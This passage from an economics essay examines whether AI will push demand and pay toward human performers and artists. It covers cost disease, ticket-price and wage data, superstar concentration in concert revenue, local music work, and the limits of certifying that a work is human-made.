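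The arts also start from a small base. According to Forethought, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6 percent. Suppose that spending on the sector rises by 1.5 percent for every 1 percent rise in income, which would make it a clear luxury, and that relative prices don't change. Doubling everyone's income would then raise the sector's share of GDP from 1.1 to about 1.6 percent. Incomes would have to grow more than eightyfold for the share to reach 10 percent. Rising relative prices could speed this up, but only if audiences kept attending at the higher prices.

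Time limits demand as well. Trammell describes a person who divides a day between human performers and machine-made entertainment:

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + L

Here L is the share of time spent with human performers, and N is the quality of the alternative. Each unit of time moved to human performers adds 1 to satisfaction and subtracts N(1 − e⁻ᴷ). Once N is high enough for the loss to exceed 1, this person wouldn't go to a concert even if it were free. The cutoff is this sharp only because the formula treats every hour of live music as equally enjoyable. Most people would probably still go to a few concerts a year, but might skip the ones they now attend for lack of anything better to do.

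Attendance figures don't show a general move toward live art. The National Endowment for the Arts found that the share of American adults who had seen a musical in the past year fell from 16.5 percent in 2017 to 10.3 percent in 2022, and the share who had seen a play fell from 9.4 to 4.5 percent. The pandemic explains much of the decline. Broadway's audience has since recovered, with 14.7 million admissions in the 2024–25 season compared with 14.8 million in 2018–19, according to the Broadway League. The average ticket price rose only from about $124 to $129 between those seasons, while consumer prices rose by about a quarter. After inflation, theatergoers paid roughly a sixth less per ticket, whereas cost disease predicts that ticket prices will rise faster than inflation.

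Big concerts fit the prediction better. The average ticket price for the top 100 tours in North America rose from $91.86 in 2019 to $122.84 in 2023, according to the trade publication Pollstar. That 34 percent increase compares with 19 percent for consumer prices.

Performers' pay also moved in different directions. In Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, the median hourly wage of musicians and singers rose from $30.39 in May 2019 to $42.45 in May 2024, a gain of about 14 percent after inflation. Actors' median wage rose from $20.43 to $23.33, but fell about 7 percent after inflation. These payroll figures don't measure hours worked, and they exclude the self-employed, including musicians who play in bars and at weddings.

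### Skills that AI lacks

Imas expects buyers to want a person even when a machine could do the work. Wong argues that machines will remain unable to do some of the work, because it depends on knowledge that is not in any record AI could learn from, such as what a teacher senses when a student has stopped listening. In Wong's model, AI therefore has no first-hand skill, however cheap computing becomes.

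How much protection this gives people depends on that zero. Suppose that a task requires knowledge from records, D, and first-hand skill, H, in equal measure, and that one is a poor substitute for the other. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is

q = 2/(1/D + 1/H)

A person with 1 unit each of knowledge and first-hand skill produces 1 unit of output. AI with unlimited knowledge but no first-hand skill produces nothing. With a tenth of the person's first-hand skill, it produces almost 0.2 units, and with half, it nearly matches the person. AI that learned to imitate even part of a music teacher's sensitivity could therefore compete on price, and the human jobs that Wong calls permanent would no longer be safe.

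Wong also assumes that demand for human-intensive work is inelastic, so buyers keep paying as it gets more expensive. By Wong's account, the prices of personal services and education have risen by only 0.6 to 1.3 percent a year relative to consumer goods since 1950. At 1 percent a year, relative prices take about 70 years to double.

Live music depends more on what audiences prefer than on what machines can do. Since 2022, the London show ABBA Voyage has presented digital likenesses of the group's four singers, accompanied by a live band. Its audiences accept virtual stars, at least when the stars are already famous and real musicians share the stage.

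### Who fills the arenas

If more money does flow to live music, a few performers may receive most of it. In *The Economics of Real Superstars* (2005), the economist Alan Krueger studied concert sales reported to Pollstar. The top 1 percent of artists took 26 percent of revenue in 1982 and 56 percent in 2003, and the share of the top 5 percent rose from 62 to 84 percent. Krueger's book *Rockonomics* (2019) put the top 1 percent's share at 60 percent in 2017.

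Suppose audiences spend an extra $100 million on 1,000 acts, and the money is split among them as revenue was in 2003.

| Acts | Share of the extra money | Extra revenue per act |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 56% | $5.6 million |
| Next 40 | 28% | $700,000 |
| Other 950 | 16% | about $17,000 |

Each act still has to pay its crew and share the money with venues and promoters. Every act gains in this example, but an act in the top ten gains more than 300 times as much as one of the 950.

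Concert prices and concentration both rose in Krueger's data. Average concert prices rose 82 percent between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose 17 percent. Krueger considered both cost disease and superstar effects, but tentatively concluded that the main cause was a change in the record business. Musicians used to keep tickets cheap partly because concerts sold albums. Once fans could copy music for free, bands had less reason to hold prices down. Krueger called this the Bowie theory, after David Bowie's prediction that music would become like running water or electricity.

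AI could push in the same direction. If AI songs reduce what musicians earn from streaming, those who can fill a hall have more reason to tour and charge full price. People who make background music for videos usually can't draw a concert audience.

Taylor Swift's Eras Tour shows how large an audience one live performer can reach. It sold about $2.08 billion in tickets to 10.2 million people over 149 shows, according to figures her company gave the *New York Times* in 2024. The average audience was about 68,000. Pollstar estimated that the tour took in $1.04 billion in 2023, or 11 percent of the total for that year's top 100 tours worldwide. Screens and amplification let a performer reach so many people at once that stadium shows now resemble the recordings in Rosen's account of superstars, although the star still has to perform every show in person.

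Trammell notes that labor could keep a sizable share of the economy's income just because a few top entertainers earn so much, while everyone else's wages shrink relative to total output. A version of the hopeful forecast would then be correct, but most performers would be no better off than their colleagues in the digital arts.

### Weddings, lessons and small rooms

A wedding band can play only one wedding at a time, and couples tend to marry on the same summer Saturdays. Suppose the best band in town plays 50 weddings a year at $4,000 each, so its five members share $200,000 before expenses. If local demand doubles, the band can raise its fee, but the additional couples have to hire other bands. A piano teacher with 30 pupils a week faces a similar limit. Growth in this kind of work therefore supports more performers and teachers, which makes it the creative work most likely to provide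 middle incomes for many people.

Cost disease applies to local work too. Musicians at a small club, like the players in the horn quintet, keep up with pay elsewhere only if audiences accept higher prices. Suppose pay in other jobs doubles and the club raises its tickets from $20 to $40. If 50 of its 200 customers then stay home, ticket revenue rises by only half, and musicians paid a share of it fall behind.

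Couples can hire a DJ or use a playlist for their wedding instead of a band, which limits what the band can charge. AI may also send more musicians into local work. Composers who lose commissions for advertising music can start teaching or playing at parties, and if thousands did, the added competition would push pay down, as in the earlier example of five illustrators.

Imas points out that the relational sector is much broader than art, in answer to the objection that not everyone can be an artist. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. This makes the forecast more plausible for workers in general but less useful to artists, because a large shift in spending toward human work could go mostly to nurses, teachers and waiters.

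McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, are more pessimistic about how many people such work can support. They predict that value will concentrate among the owners of AI infrastructure and a small group of people paid for being verifiably human, while those in between, including most of today's knowledge workers, lose their bargaining power. They expect much of the demand for expensive human work to come from people who have profited from AI, and acknowledge that this demand may support few livelihoods. They also concede that nobody has yet systematically shown that demand for human-made work rises with its price, as it would for a true status good.

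### Proof that a person made it

People at a concert can usually see who is performing, but someone who buys a picture online often has to guess who made it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. The median participant got 60 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

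Participants also tended to think that the pictures they liked were human-made. They thought so of their favorite picture 76.6 percent of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures 54.6 percent of the time. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose a favorite that AI had made. In every group, whatever its opinion of AI art, between a third and two-fifths of participants had an AI-made favorite that they believed was human-made. Buyers like these might pay extra for human art but unknowingly buy AI pictures.

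The problem gets worse as AI work multiplies. Suppose a buyer would pay $10 extra for a picture that is certainly human-made, and proportionally less as that probability falls. The table compares the buyer's own judgment, which is right for 60 percent of pictures, with a certificate that is right 98 percent of the time.

| AI share of pictures on sale | Chance that a picture the buyer thinks is human really is | Extra payment | Chance that a certified picture is human | Extra payment |
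|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | $6.00 | 98% | $9.80 |
| 90% | 14% | $1.43 | 84% | $8.45 |
| 99% | 1.5% | $0.15 | 33% | $3.31 |

A certificate for human work has to become more accurate as AI spreads. When AI makes almost all the pictures on sale, even a certifier that rarely makes mistakes can approve more AI pictures than there are human ones.

Labels that rely on sellers' honesty are easy to evade. Apple Music introduced AI tags in March 2026, and the music distributor DistroKid added a disclosure option in May, according to the newsletter The AI Musicpreneur (2026). But if a label makes listeners pay less, sellers of AI music have a reason to leave it off. None of the AI-written novels in the earlier study of genre fiction carried a disclosure. Wrong labels are harmful too. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes research by Sarah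 Wu and Kevin Holmes in which the label dulled people's experience of the music even when a human had composed it. Musicians who haven't used AI could lose listeners if a detector wrongly flags their work.

McGurk and Khachaturov propose treating proof of human origin as labor infrastructure, a system workers need in order to be paid properly, rather than as a luxury label for consumers. Existing tools such as Content Credentials attach a signed history to a file, including edits and any recorded use of AI, but that history doesn't establish how much a person contributed. For example, a painter could copy an AI picture onto canvas by hand and sign a genuine photograph of the result.

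Their system would instead record people's roles in the work, such as who wrote it, who reviewed it and who is answerable for it. Since most future work will probably mix human and AI contributions, they ask whether a person's judgment or attention is an essential part of what the customer is buying. A novelist who uses AI to check spelling would pass easily, but it is less clear whether someone who chooses the best of 50 AI-written drafts would. Mandel and Imas found that even slight AI involvement lowered the value of art disproportionately, so buyers may be stricter than this standard.

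Proving that a person made a work can also turn into surveillance, with software recording every brushstroke. McGurk and Khachaturov want systems to collect only the minimum evidence a claim requires, and they rule out monitoring workers' emotions. But limited evidence may not settle a dispute, as the Chinese illustrators who drew live to defend themselves found.

The company that runs the certificates could also keep much of the premium. An illustrator whose proof of human work exists only on one platform would lose that record by leaving, so the platform can raise its commission. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want workers to be able to take their records elsewhere and outsiders to audit any score that ranks people by how human they seem. Cost would remain an obstacle for small sellers. A $300 annual fee is 1 percent of income for an artist who earns $30,000 from art and 10 percent for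 one who earns $3,000.

Certification pays only if customers value what it certifies. Conlon and Schwardmann gave buyers truthful labels at no cost, and buyers remembered them correctly for 93 percent of games. The labels still didn't measurably raise what people would pay for human designs. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that familiarity between a maker and a customer might work better, which a wedding singer or portrait painter already has.
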